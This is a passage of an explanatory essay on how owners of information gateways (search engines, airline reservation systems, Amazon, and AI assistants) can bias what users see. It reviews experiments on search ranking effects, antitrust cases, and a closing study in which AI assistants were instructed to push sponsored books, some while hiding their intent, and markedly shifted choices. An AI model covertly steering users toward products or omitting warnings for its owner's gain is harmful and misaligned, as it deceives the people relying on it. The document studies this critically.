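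The first case would probably apply if Ruth's assistant favoured its owner's pharmacy, and the second might apply if it favoured its owner's free health site. But in the second case the neglected rival has less reason to invest in its articles, and Ruth may need that rival to check the favoured site. The model includes the value users get from the sellers but not the loss of a separate source.

### If the assumptions fail

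In the original example, all 300 users know the policy of recommending 3 in 7 bad remedies. Real users don't know an assistant's policy. If Ruth suspects that the assistant recommends everything, she learns nothing from its recommendations and won't buy. An owner therefore gains from committing to a policy that users can rely on. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to senders who commit through law, contracts, reputation or public registration, as when researchers register a drug trial before they enrol anyone. They also show that a sender who can't commit never does better than one who can against receivers who understand the situation, so 180 sales is the maximum.

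That limit does not hold if users are mistaken about the policy. If they believe a slanted assistant is honest, it can recommend all 300 remedies, and everyone buys. Then 210 people lose and 90 gain, which is much worse than if they had ignored the assistant. Publishing the policy would prevent this, but users would then be back in the first example, where they know everything about the policy and still gain nothing.

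A fixed motive is also unrealistic, since an owner will care about some answers and not others. Suppose the owner earns commission on 30 of the 300 remedies, 9 of those 30 are good, and users can't tell which 30 earn commission. The assistant is honest about the other 270, which yields 81 correct recommendations, and it recommends all 30 that earn commission. Of its 111 recommendations, 90 are right, so a user who follows one has an 81% chance of a good purchase. Slanting only a few answers does less harm overall, but the assistant's good record on the other remedies helps to sell the 21 bad ones that earn commission.

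Reputation should push the other way, but a modest threat to it may change nothing. Suppose each bad purchase later costs the owner money in refunds or lost customers. If that cost is larger than the commission, the owner stops recommending bad remedies. If it is even slightly smaller, the owner recommends the same 90 as before, because each of them still makes money.

The cost to the owner of misleading users also depends on whether anyone finds out. If one in ten buyers of a bad remedy discovers the mistake, honesty is more profitable only when the owner would lose more than ten commissions from each buyer who does. Reputation is therefore likely to work well against wrong train times, which users soon notice, and badly against a remedy that in rare cases damages the liver. Users who find out must also be able to leave. The owner of an exclusive gateway can disappoint users without losing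 them, so reputation restrains it least, unless a regulator or a newspaper makes the failure costly in some other way.

The last assumption is that users reason perfectly, but some departures from perfect reasoning would help them. If all 300 users stubbornly refused to buy unless they were 80% sure a remedy was good, the owner's best policy would be to recommend only 22 or 23 bad remedies along with the 90 good ones. Good purchases would then outnumber bad ones by about 67. Users would risk little by being this strict, since the recommendations they'd turn down under the old policy were worth nothing to them on average. Ruth can't change the owner's policy alone, because the owner has no reason to change it for one customer, but a hospital system choosing an assistant for thousands of staff might be able to.

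Most departures probably harm users. A perfect reasoner who knows the policy can't do worse on average by listening, because she could always ignore what she hears. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion may not be fully rational. In their example of a lobbyist and a rational politician, the lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none, and never gains from a slanted one. Yet industry-funded studies often favour their sponsors, as in the cancer-drug figures that Goldman cites. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that lobbyists' payoffs may differ from those in the example, that lobbyists may be unable to commit to reporting results honestly, or that the studies' intended readers may not be fully rational.

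## What did biased search rankings do to people's opinions?

Experiments are needed to measure how far a slanted gateway moves real people, because theory only shows how far it could move people who reason perfectly. The best-known experiments, which used search results, are five that the American psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published in a 2015 paper, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They found that when a ranking favours one side, the opinions of people who use it shift towards that side, and they called this the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). Epstein (2023) later attached the paper to testimony before the US Senate.

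### The same thirty pages in a different order

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Epstein and Robertson wanted participants with no loyalty to either candidate, so they asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated both and said which they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which listed 30 real web pages, six per screen. Afterwards they rated the candidates again and said again which they would vote for.

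All participants could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Participants spent most of their time on the first screen, as people do with real search engines, so the order largely determined what they read.

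Epstein and Robertson also checked whether people noticed the bias. Asking about it directly might have suggested it, so they asked whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, and counted those whose comments mentioned bias. In the first experiment, 25% of the people who saw a biased ranking mentioned bias. The next two experiments placed one result favouring the other candidate high on the first screen, a technique called masking. When that result was in fourth place, 15% mentioned bias. When it was in third, nobody did, although the other five results on the screen all favoured the same candidate.

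The fourth experiment repeated the third online, with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. They saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, all candidates they knew well.

| Experiment | People who saw a biased ranking | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before and after | "Vote manipulation power" | Net movement per 100 people | Showed no awareness of bias |
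|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22 | 75% |
| San Diego, mask in fourth place | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 28 | 85% |
| San Diego, mask in third place | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16 | 100% |
| US online, mask in third place | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 19 | 91.4% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

### Why the percentages sound so large

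Epstein and Robertson report their results as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate:

Vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 40 people in 100 support a candidate before searching and 55 do afterwards, support has risen by 37.5%, though the net gain is only 15 people in 100. If the candidate had started with 20 supporters, the same gain would be a 75% rise.

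Vote manipulation power is useful when undecided voters start out evenly split, because it then equals the lead that the favoured candidate ends up with among them. But it is easy to mistake for the share of people who changed their minds, and even Epstein's own later work describes it that way. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper in the same series, describes the 2015 experiments as shifting the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The 80% was the vote manipulation power among moderate Republicans in the online experiment. No experiment as a whole had a net movement of more than 28 people in 100.

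The figure is also unstable in small groups. In the first San Diego experiment, only 8 of the 34 people in the Gillard group preferred her before searching, and 22 did afterwards. In the Abbott group, support for him rose from 23 people to 24. Nearly all of the 48.4% came from one small group that happened to start out heavily against the candidate its ranking favoured. The online experiment is much better evidence. Its 19 in 100 is still a large shift for a few minutes of reading.

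The results from India weaken the claim of "20% or more". On balance, fewer than 4 people in 100 moved toward the favoured candidate, and the vote manipulation power was 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson reach 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from that candidate, arguing that a search company could identify such people and show them something else. Perhaps it could, but excluding everyone who responded the wrong way would make almost any form of persuasion look stronger. Even with those people included, the effect is too large to put down to chance.

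### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson, David Lazer and Christo Wilson (2017) then tested ways of weakening the effect in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. They asked 3,600 people from 39 countries, most of them Americans, to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015. When participants saw no warning, the vote manipulation power was 39.0%, very close to the earlier online result, and the net movement was again 19 people in 100.

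Some participants instead saw a banner stating which candidate the rankings favoured, Cameron or Miliband. This cut the figure to 22.1%, or 11 people in 100. Others saw the banner and a label beside every result showing which candidate it favoured, and the figure fell to 13.8%, or 6.5 people in 100. People who saw the labels also spent more time on lower-ranked pages, especially around the sixteenth result, where the labels showed that the results began to favour the other candidate.

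The banner also exposed a weakness in how these experiments measure awareness. It told people that their results were biased, yet only 21.5% of participants in that experiment mentioned bias when asked whether anything had bothered them. Some may have read the warning and not minded. The finding that almost nobody noticed a masked ranking is therefore partly due to the question, and the true number who noticed was probably higher. The researchers treat their count as a minimum.

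Only alternating the results favouring each candidate removed the effect altogether. Among the 400 people who saw alternating results without a warning, 91 still changed their vote, but the changes largely cancelled out, with 52 moving to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. Unlike the warnings, this arrangement protected people without asking them to be vigilant. Such an equal-time rule suits a race between two candidates better than a question like Ruth's, where it could give a rumour about her migraine tablets the same prominence as a clinical trial.

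### One answer instead of thirty links

A few years later, Epstein turned to systems that give a single answer. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans. The experiments used the answer boxes that Google had begun to place above its links and a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

Putting a biased answer box above equally biased search results added little to their effect. Vote manipulation power rose from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though people clicked on fewer results (3.35 on average, down from 4.25). In the next experiment, the search results alternated between the candidates and only the box was biased, yet vote manipulation power was still 38.6%. The box was bluntly worded (e.g. "Julia Gillard is the better candidate"), and it changed people's votes without significantly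 changing how much they liked or trusted either politician. One might expect this from people who have no stake in the choice and follow the only recommendation they are given.

In the third experiment, 1,138 people asked the simulated voice assistant questions about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rivals in Australia's 2019 election. One biased answer produced a vote manipulation power of 43.8%, four produced 59.5% and six produced 65.8%. In an evenly split group of 100 people, the favoured candidate would gain 22, 30 and 33 votes respectively. When the second of four answers favoured the other candidate, which again masked the bias, the share of people who reported bias fell from 23.5% to 5.1%, and the effect on votes hardly changed.

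These numbers are larger than those for search rankings, but the experiment tested contradictory factual claims, which are cruder than slant. The assistant told some people that Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and it told others the reverse. At least one of those statements had to be false, and an American who believed it had a good reason to switch candidates. The experiment shows that people will act on an assistant's factual claims when they know nothing else about the subject. It doesn't show how far an assistant could change their opinions by selecting among true statements, and its answers were scripted recordings, much simpler than the conversations people have with assistants today.

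### Does a high rank persuade people, or only get their attention?

A biased ranking could change people's opinions in two ways. People may give extra weight to whatever they read first, or they may open only the top results and read mostly one side. Epstein and Robertson's design can't separate these two effects, because nearly all the results on the first screen favoured one candidate.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate them in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed 364 people with mild views a single page of ten search results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. In the most biased version, all five results for one side came before the five for the other. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

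About 70% of participants changed their view by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but their views changed no more when the search ranking was heavily biased than when it was mixed. In a further analysis, the data were more than eight times as probable if the ranking made no difference as if it did.

Draws and colleagues did not find the effect, but their main test measured only how far people moved, and a ranking could push people towards one side without making them move further overall. When they compared directions in the most biased version, people who saw the supporting results first had moved 0.50 points towards support, while those who saw the opposing results first had moved 0.17 points towards opposition. They hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. They also suggest that a page split five to five may have been too weak a manipulation.

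The pages people read seem to have affected their opinions more than the order in which those pages were ranked. People who opened a larger share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive, and among the 77 who read equally from both sides, the order made no detectable difference. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a similar finding from an experiment in which the bias of a ranking helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to an article.

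If this is right, a ranking influences people mostly by determining what they read, and they can escape that influence by scrolling down, which Ruth can't do with an assistant's answer.

### From a mock election to a real one

Most participants lost nothing by going along with the first screen of results, because they were Americans choosing a candidate in an old Australian election. Net movement was 19 people in 100 among these participants and fewer than 4 in 100 among Indians choosing their own government, though the Indian experiments also differed in the number of candidates and the pages available.

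All the participants were also undecided, by design. Epstein and Robertson fairly respond that undecided voters settle close elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) extended the method to opinions about artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation, and again screened out people with strong opinions. A study that included more divisive subjects suggests that this screening matters. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) showed 483 people search results and AI-generated podcasts, and found that attitudes changed more on moderately controversial topics, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion, gun control and immigration.

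The shifts in opinion may not last. In the 2015 experiments, participants searched once, for between five and eleven minutes on average, and voted again immediately. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect could be transient, but they expect repetition to strengthen it. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 study by Epstein, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts. However, repeated exposure to one side doesn't closely resemble a real campaign, because voters also hear from the opponent.

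The most interesting weakness is that participants had no rival sources. Participants in the 2017 experiments were instructed not to use any other search engine, or their participation would be invalid. This makes the results a poor forecast of an election in which voters also have television, newspapers and relatives. But the experiments are more relevant to Ruth than to most voters, because they come close to the situation of someone with an exclusive gateway. Epstein and colleagues accepted in 2017 that their results were an "upper-bound" on the influence of rankings, partly because they had used the most biased pages they could find.

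Some of the claims about real elections lack that caution. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest lead a search company could overturn in a two-candidate race by multiplying the share of voters with internet access, the share of those voters who are undecided, and the vote manipulation power. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a power of 25%, that lead is 2 percentage points. With the 10.6% power measured in India, it is about 0.85 points, which means moving roughly 0.4% of all votes. The 2015 paper describes the effect of Fox News on the 2000 US election as small compared with SEME, but its own estimate for Fox is 0.4% to 0.7% of votes, which is about the same size as the SEME effect on these assumptions.

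Epstein went much further in ProMarket, writing that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper had noted that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. But Google would have tipped a close election only if its rankings favoured one candidate, voters followed them, and the other candidate would otherwise have won.

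### Did Google tilt its rankings?

For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson, Jiang and colleagues recruited 187 people shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration and had them install a browser extension that recorded their Google results. The researchers scored each website by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared it on Twitter. They found little sign that Google was showing people on each side news that favored their own side. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so the ranking moved the average slightly to the right.

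A 2023 follow-up by Robertson and another group compared what Google showed people with what they chose to read during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Republicans and Democrats saw fairly similar news sources in their results. They differed more in which results they clicked, and still more in the news they read across the web. The Tech Policy Press article *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select into Echo Chambers When Searching Google* notes that the samples numbered only in the hundreds, and quotes the researchers' warning that their findings don't prove Google's algorithms harmless.

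More fundamentally, that comparison would detect a search engine that gave Republicans and Democrats different news, but it would miss a bias towards one candidate if Google showed it to everybody, because both groups would still see much the same results. The 2018 audit is better suited to finding that kind of bias, but it scored websites by their audiences, and a newspaper that Democrats like to share can still publish an article that damages a Democrat.

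Other audits are inconclusive. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than from visits made without it. A review of earlier work in *Novelty in News Search* also concludes that fears of search engines trapping people among like-minded sources are overstated, but it notes some evidence of a modest left lean in Google's results. Such a lean could come from Google's choices, or from what publishers write and other sites link to. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that the short extracts under each link generally used more partisan language than the pages they came from, for both left-leaning and right-leaning searches.

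A search engine's design can matter a lot even if nobody intends it to favour a side. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) varied the search engine, the user's location, the language and the attitude expressed in the query. Of these, the choice of search engine most affected how much polarising, low-credibility material appeared in the results.

Epstein believes the bias is deliberate. *The Answer Bot Effect* reports that election monitoring projects have preserved more than 1.5 million pieces of online content that voters saw, with enough political bias to have shifted millions of votes. The recorded content can be evidence of bias, but it doesn't show how anyone voted, so the vote estimate is another extrapolation. As evidence of intent, the paper cites emails leaked to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2018, in which Google employees discussed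 changing search results to counter Trump's travel ban. Google said it never made the proposed changes.

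## What have the owners of earlier gateways done with their position?

Companies that owned earlier gateways often favoured their own products. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that any search engine swayed an election, because rivals who lost sales complained and regulators could demand internal records. The best-documented cases are airline reservation systems, Google's comparison shopping service and Amazon's own brands. Ranking the owner's product first doesn't prove favouritism, though, because the product may deserve the place.

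### The first line on the travel agent's screen

American Airlines began putting terminals for its reservation system, SABRE, in travel agents' offices in 1976, and United Airlines offered agents a system called Apollo. The big airlines had earlier discussed building a shared system. That plan collapsed when American and United pulled out, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), which grew out of a later lawsuit against the two airlines.

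An agent with either system could book seats on other airlines too. By the early 1980s, agencies using SABRE took in 43% of US travel agency revenue, and those using Apollo 27%. Few agencies had more than one system, because a second meant more training and another set of accounts. A traveller who phoned an agent therefore depended on a single gateway, and only the agent could see the screen.

The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), an appeals court judgment on the rules that later banned this bias, describes one way to produce it. Suppose a customer wants to leave Denver for New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it ranks Frontier's flight as if it left 30 minutes from the requested time. United's flight is only 25 minutes away, so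 the system lists it first.

The screen showed the real departure times, so an alert agent would still know which flight was closer to noon. But many customers don't care about 25 minutes. The screen also had room for only eight flights, so a few such penalties could move a competitor's flight to the next screen, which the agent might never open.

Other methods were harder to spot. In comments filed in 2003, the US Department of Justice described owners who loaded their own fare cuts first and their fare increases last. In extreme cases, the systems deleted some of the competitors' sale fares. The systems also had more accurate information about the owner's seats, because the airline's internal reservations usually ran on the same computers. This gave agents who wanted a booking to go through a good reason to choose the owner's flight.

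A 1981 study by Sabre found that more than half of the system's sales came from the first line of the screen and almost 92% from the first screen. Those figures don't show how many sales the bias caused, since the first line may often have held the best flight. A more useful measure is how an airline's sales changed when an agency installed that airline's system. American reported that the first 200 installations brought in an extra $20.1 million a year, or about $100,000 per agency (Edelman, 2009, *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*).

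A 1983 analysis for United estimated that giving an agent Apollo instead of a competing airline's system raised United's revenue by 13%. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, United objected that about half of the 13% was business it would have lost to a competitor's system, rather than new sales. The auditors thought the data too poor to support an estimate of their own. Some of the gain may also have come from agents favouring the airline whose system they used, rather than from the order of flights.

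Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". Travel agents and airlines without systems had already complained to Congress, which asked the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Justice Department to investigate in 1982. The Board's rules, which took effect in November 1984, banned airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to order flights. The owners could still choose other ranking criteria, but they had to disclose them to the airlines listed, load every airline's data with equal care and charge every airline the same booking fees.

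The systems competed fiercely, and some owners paid agents to take their terminals. This hadn't solved the problem, because the travellers who ended up on the flights didn't choose the system their agents used. The other airlines couldn't choose either, since they could reach each agency's customers only through that agency's system.

### Google's comparison shopping service

Comparison shopping services show what different shops charge for a product, and they rely on search engines for much of their traffic. Google brought its own, then called Froogle, to Europe in 2004, and it did poorly. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced a €2.42 billion fine against Google, quotes a 2006 internal company document: "Froogle simply doesn't work".

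In January 2008, Google began placing its own comparison service at or near the top of its search results in Germany and the United Kingdom, and it later did the same in 11 more countries. It ranked competing services with its ordinary algorithms, which it did not apply to its own. At least two of those algorithms, which BloombergQuint's *Google Fine Factsheet* dates to 2004 and 2011, tended to push comparison sites down the results. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on page four.

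The Commission objected to Google using one ranking method for competitors and another for itself, not to demotion as such. A search engine may have good reasons to demote comparison sites, since someone who has just searched may not want another page of links.

Visits to Google's service grew 14-fold in Italy and 45-fold in the United Kingdom after the promotion began there. These multiples are large partly because the service had few visitors to start with, so the competitors' losses are better evidence. After the demotions, some sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the United Kingdom, 80% in France and up to 92% in Germany. Some later recovered part of that traffic.

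The Commission said that other factors could not explain the sudden drops. Project DISCO's *The Google Shopping Decision*, published on the blog of a trade association that Google belongs to, argues that competitors may have lost traffic for reasons unrelated to Google's conduct. It points out that the British map site Streetmap declined for reasons other than the prominence of Google Maps. Such reasons may explain a slow decline in traffic to comparison sites, but shoppers' habits rarely change enough overnight to cut a site's traffic by 85%.

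The case began with competitors' complaints to the Commission, including one in 2009 from Foundem, a small British comparison site. Any site could see its own ranking, but the Commission could also demand Google's documents and about 1.7 billion search queries. This evidence helped it establish that Google had treated its own service differently.

On 10 September 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Google's final appeal. It upheld the finding of abuse because comparison sites got a large share of their visitors from Google, searchers concentrate on the first few results, and the sites had no effective way to replace the traffic they lost. It did not rule that a dominant company may never favour its own products. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission had closed its own investigation of Google in January 2013, after concluding that the company's changes could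 plausibly be seen as improvements to its search results.

### Amazon's own brands

Amazon runs a marketplace where other companies sell, and it competes with them through its own brands, including Amazon Basics and others, such as Solimo, that don't carry its name. It earns fees when somebody buys a competitor's batteries, and it can also earn the manufacturer's profit when they buy Amazon's.

Anyone can search Amazon, so studying its rankings didn't require a regulator's files. For The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), journalists ran 11,342 popular searches on one day in January 2021 and analysed the 3,492 that returned an Amazon product on the first page. They defined Amazon products as the company's own brands and devices, plus other companies' brands sold only on Amazon.

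Amazon's products filled 5.8% of the places on the page but 19.5% of the top spots. Competing brands filled 76.9% of the places and 20.8% of the top spots, and paid advertisements filled the rest. Relative to their share of places, Amazon's products came first about twelve times as often as competing brands.

Most of that advantage depends on what counts as a search result. Of the Amazon products in the top spot, 83.9% were labelled "featured from our brands". Amazon said these were "merchandising placements", not search results, and that it did not favour its brands in search. Without these placements, Amazon's share of top spots would be about 3%, still about twice the rate of competing brands relative to their numbers. But a shopper sees an Amazon product first whatever Amazon calls the slot. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 US adults that The Markup commissioned, only 17% expected the first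 unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands, while about half expected the bestselling, best-rated or cheapest product.

The Markup also tested whether quality could explain the order. It trained a statistical model to predict which of the top two unsponsored products on a page came first. The model was right 73.2% of the time when it used star ratings, numbers of reviews and five other features, including whether a product was Amazon's. It was right 63.5% of the time without the information about Amazon, and 70.7% of the time with only that information. Ownership therefore predicted the order better than any measure of quality the journalists had.

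They left out price because pack sizes differ. That omission matters a lot, because Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, found that Amazon's brands cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for the products listed alongside them. A search engine that favoured cheaper products would put many of Amazon's brands near the top even if it ignored who owned them.

Farronato and colleagues also used real shoppers' searches, which reflect personalised details such as delivery times. They recruited 184 frequent Amazon customers, who installed a browser extension that recorded 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. Within the same search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products. After the economists adjusted for price, ratings, number of reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product's title matched the search, the advantage fell to 3.8 places.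 For comparison, paying for an advertisement was associated with a gain of about 6.6 places.

More than a third of the raw advantage thus came from things shoppers could see and might want. The remaining 3.8 places could reflect favouritism or information that only Amazon has, such as how often people who click on a product buy it.

### Telling favouritism from quality

The owners argue in their defence that a company can often serve people better when it controls both the gateway and the product. SABRE did have more reliable information about American's seats. But American's ownership of SABRE helped create that advantage, so a travel agent who chose American because of it was responding partly to American's control of the gateway.

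Amazon's reviews raise the same problem. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) points out that a prominent product sells more and therefore collects more reviews. If Amazon's products have more reviews because Amazon promoted them, adjusting for reviews makes the favouritism look smaller than it is. The figure of 3.8 places could be too high or too low.

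Moving the same search result to a different position separates the effect of position from the effect of relevance. In the Commission's evidence, the first Google result lost about half its clicks when it was moved to third place, even though it was just as relevant as before. This shows how valuable the top position is, but not whether Google's own product deserved it.

A sudden change in ranking can help show whether a gateway favors its own products or they rank higher because they are better, since the quality of thousands of products doesn't change in a month. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, examined more than 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites. With only basic adjustments for product characteristics, Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher on average than other products. Shortly after the EU named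 Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, a status that brings extra legal duties, this advantage fell from 30 places to 20, while the rankings of other major brands didn't change.

The fall happened around the world while Amazon was under pressure from regulators in Europe and the United States, which suggests that at least ten places of the earlier advantage were Amazon's choice. A later version of the work, Waldfogel's *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), found that about three quarters of the change came from which products Amazon displayed at all, and the rest from the order in which it ranked them. The 2023 study by Farronato and colleagues couldn't detect the larger effect because it compared only products already in the results.

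Even deliberate favouritism may do shoppers little harm. In a 2025 study, Farronato and colleagues used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers and random products from others, and changed nothing for the rest. They asked participants to choose household products such as batteries and paper towels. To give the choices consequences, they bought a random third of participants one of the products they had chosen. Most of the data came from the 1,579 people who completed the task.

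Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They searched no harder and were no less satisfied. The economists then modeled shoppers' preferences to estimate the value people got from a search, beyond what they paid. Removing Amazon's brands would reduce that value by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search. Removing the same number of random products would reduce it by 3.0%.

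They also tested what would happen if Amazon stopped favouring its brands. In their model, Amazon's brands ranked about five places higher than their appeal to shoppers could explain, so some favouritism probably remained. Yet removing this advantage made shoppers worse off, by 0.3% or less, because some people particularly like Amazon's brands and would have to look further for them.

This is the best evidence for the owners' defence, but it covers only the short run. In the model, prices can adjust, but competitors can't leave the market or decide against entering it. The result also depends on an assumption about how strongly shoppers respond to price. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the research was complete. Most importantly, participants were choosing between close substitutes that they could judge fairly well. Someone who ends up with second-best batteries loses little.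 Ruth has no star rating to help her judge whether a migraine medicine causes rare liver damage, and the second-best answer could be much worse than the best one.

### When an outsider pays for silence

An owner can also sell its influence. Prat's argument that one gateway is cheaper to silence than many comes from a model he built with the economist Timothy Besley in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006). In the model, several news outlets have proof that a politician has done something wrong. If all but one stay quiet, the one that publishes gets the whole audience for the story. Each outlet therefore demands as much to stay quiet as it would earn from an exclusive, even if the politician has already paid off all the others.

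Let n be the number of outlets, a the value of an exclusive, and τ what it costs the politician to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. The total price of silence is:

Price = n × τ × a

Suppose an exclusive is worth $1 million to a news outlet, each dollar of benefit to an outlet costs a politician $2, and staying in office is worth $9 million to the politician. The politician can afford to silence four outlets ($8 million) but not five ($10 million). Silencing a single gateway would cost $2 million.

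The value of τ depends largely on who owns the outlet. Cash bribes are risky, but a politician can reward an owner who has other businesses with a government contract or a favourable regulation, which is cheaper for the politician and harder to trace. Voters in the model understand this but still can't punish the politician, because they can't tell an outlet that was rewarded for its silence from one that had nothing to report.

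Peru in the 1990s came close to having a single gateway. Vladimiro Montesinos, the de facto head of its intelligence service, kept careful records of his bribes, which John McMillan and Pablo Zoido analysed in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004). They found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times what he paid a politician. In September 2000, Channel N, a small cable channel he hadn't bribed, broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government fell within months.

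Slant can change votes even when nobody suppresses a story. *Bias in Cable News* (2017), by Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, measured this effect using Fox News's channel numbers, which varied across the United States for reasons that had little to do with local politics. People watch channels with low numbers more. Where a low number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican share of the presidential vote was about 0.3 percentage points higher.

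Fox chose its own slant, but there is no reason to think that its viewers would have responded differently if a government had paid for it. The study also avoids a weakness of the search experiments, because it measured real votes by people who had many other sources of news. Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated that without Fox, the Republican vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and six points lower in 2008. Those figures are much less certain, because they depend on a model of how viewers choose channels and change their minds.

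### What carries over to assistants

Ruth is more like a traveller in 1982 than someone using Google or Amazon. The traveller heard a recommendation from an agent who had looked at a list, and couldn't see what was on the next screen. An assistant both searches the list and makes the recommendation, whereas the agent worked for a separate business and could have noticed that the list was biased.

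The method most relevant to AI assistants is leaving things out. Where a result was placed mattered in all three commercial cases, but an assistant that gives one answer may have nothing to rank. Waldfogel found that most of the change at Amazon came from which products it displayed, which suggests that studying only the order of an assistant's citations would miss much of what its owner could do.

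An assistant's owner could also gain an advantage from better data, as the airlines did. If an assistant has live prices from its owner's shop but only last week's prices from other shops, it may have a legitimate reason to recommend the owner's shop, because that is the only price it can confirm. The user benefits from a confirmed price, but competitors can fairly object to the owner's advantage. Only tests of their products, not the history of airlines, can show whether today's companies favour themselves in any of these ways.

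The conditions that let these owners profit from their position may not hold for assistants. Google had more than 90% of general search in most of the countries concerned, whereas most people who use assistants still use search engines as well. SABRE's owner benefited because travel agents found a second system expensive to run. Opening a second assistant takes seconds, although leaving one that holds years of personal notes could be harder.

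Favouritism by an assistant would be harder to prove. When a flight appears on the second screen or a website on page four, the airline or site owner can look up its position, and The Markup could count top spots because Amazon showed its results in a grid. An assistant's answer can change with the wording of the question, the user's history or chance, and nothing in the answer shows that a fact is missing.

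It also matters who loses. Frontier and Foundem knew they were losing customers and had a motive to complain. A drug company would have the same motive if an assistant steered patients towards a competing medicine. But if an assistant left out a warning that applied to every medicine of that kind, all the manufacturers would gain and the patients would lose, though few of them would ever know that the warning existed.

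## Does a conversational answer sway people more than a list of links?

Replacing a list of links with a conversation seems to change people's choices very little, but instructing the assistant to push particular options changes them a great deal. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by running the same shopping task with a search engine and with an assistant.

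In one study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks each chose one book to receive afterward from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited people as well as the others on average, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

One group used a search engine that put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. The other four groups chatted with an assistant, which ran on one of three American models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The assistant showed its suggestions in a row that people could swipe through, with the sponsored book first. For one group, it kept to the catalogue's descriptions. For the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They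 also warned one of these three groups that the assistant would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". For another, they told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
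| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

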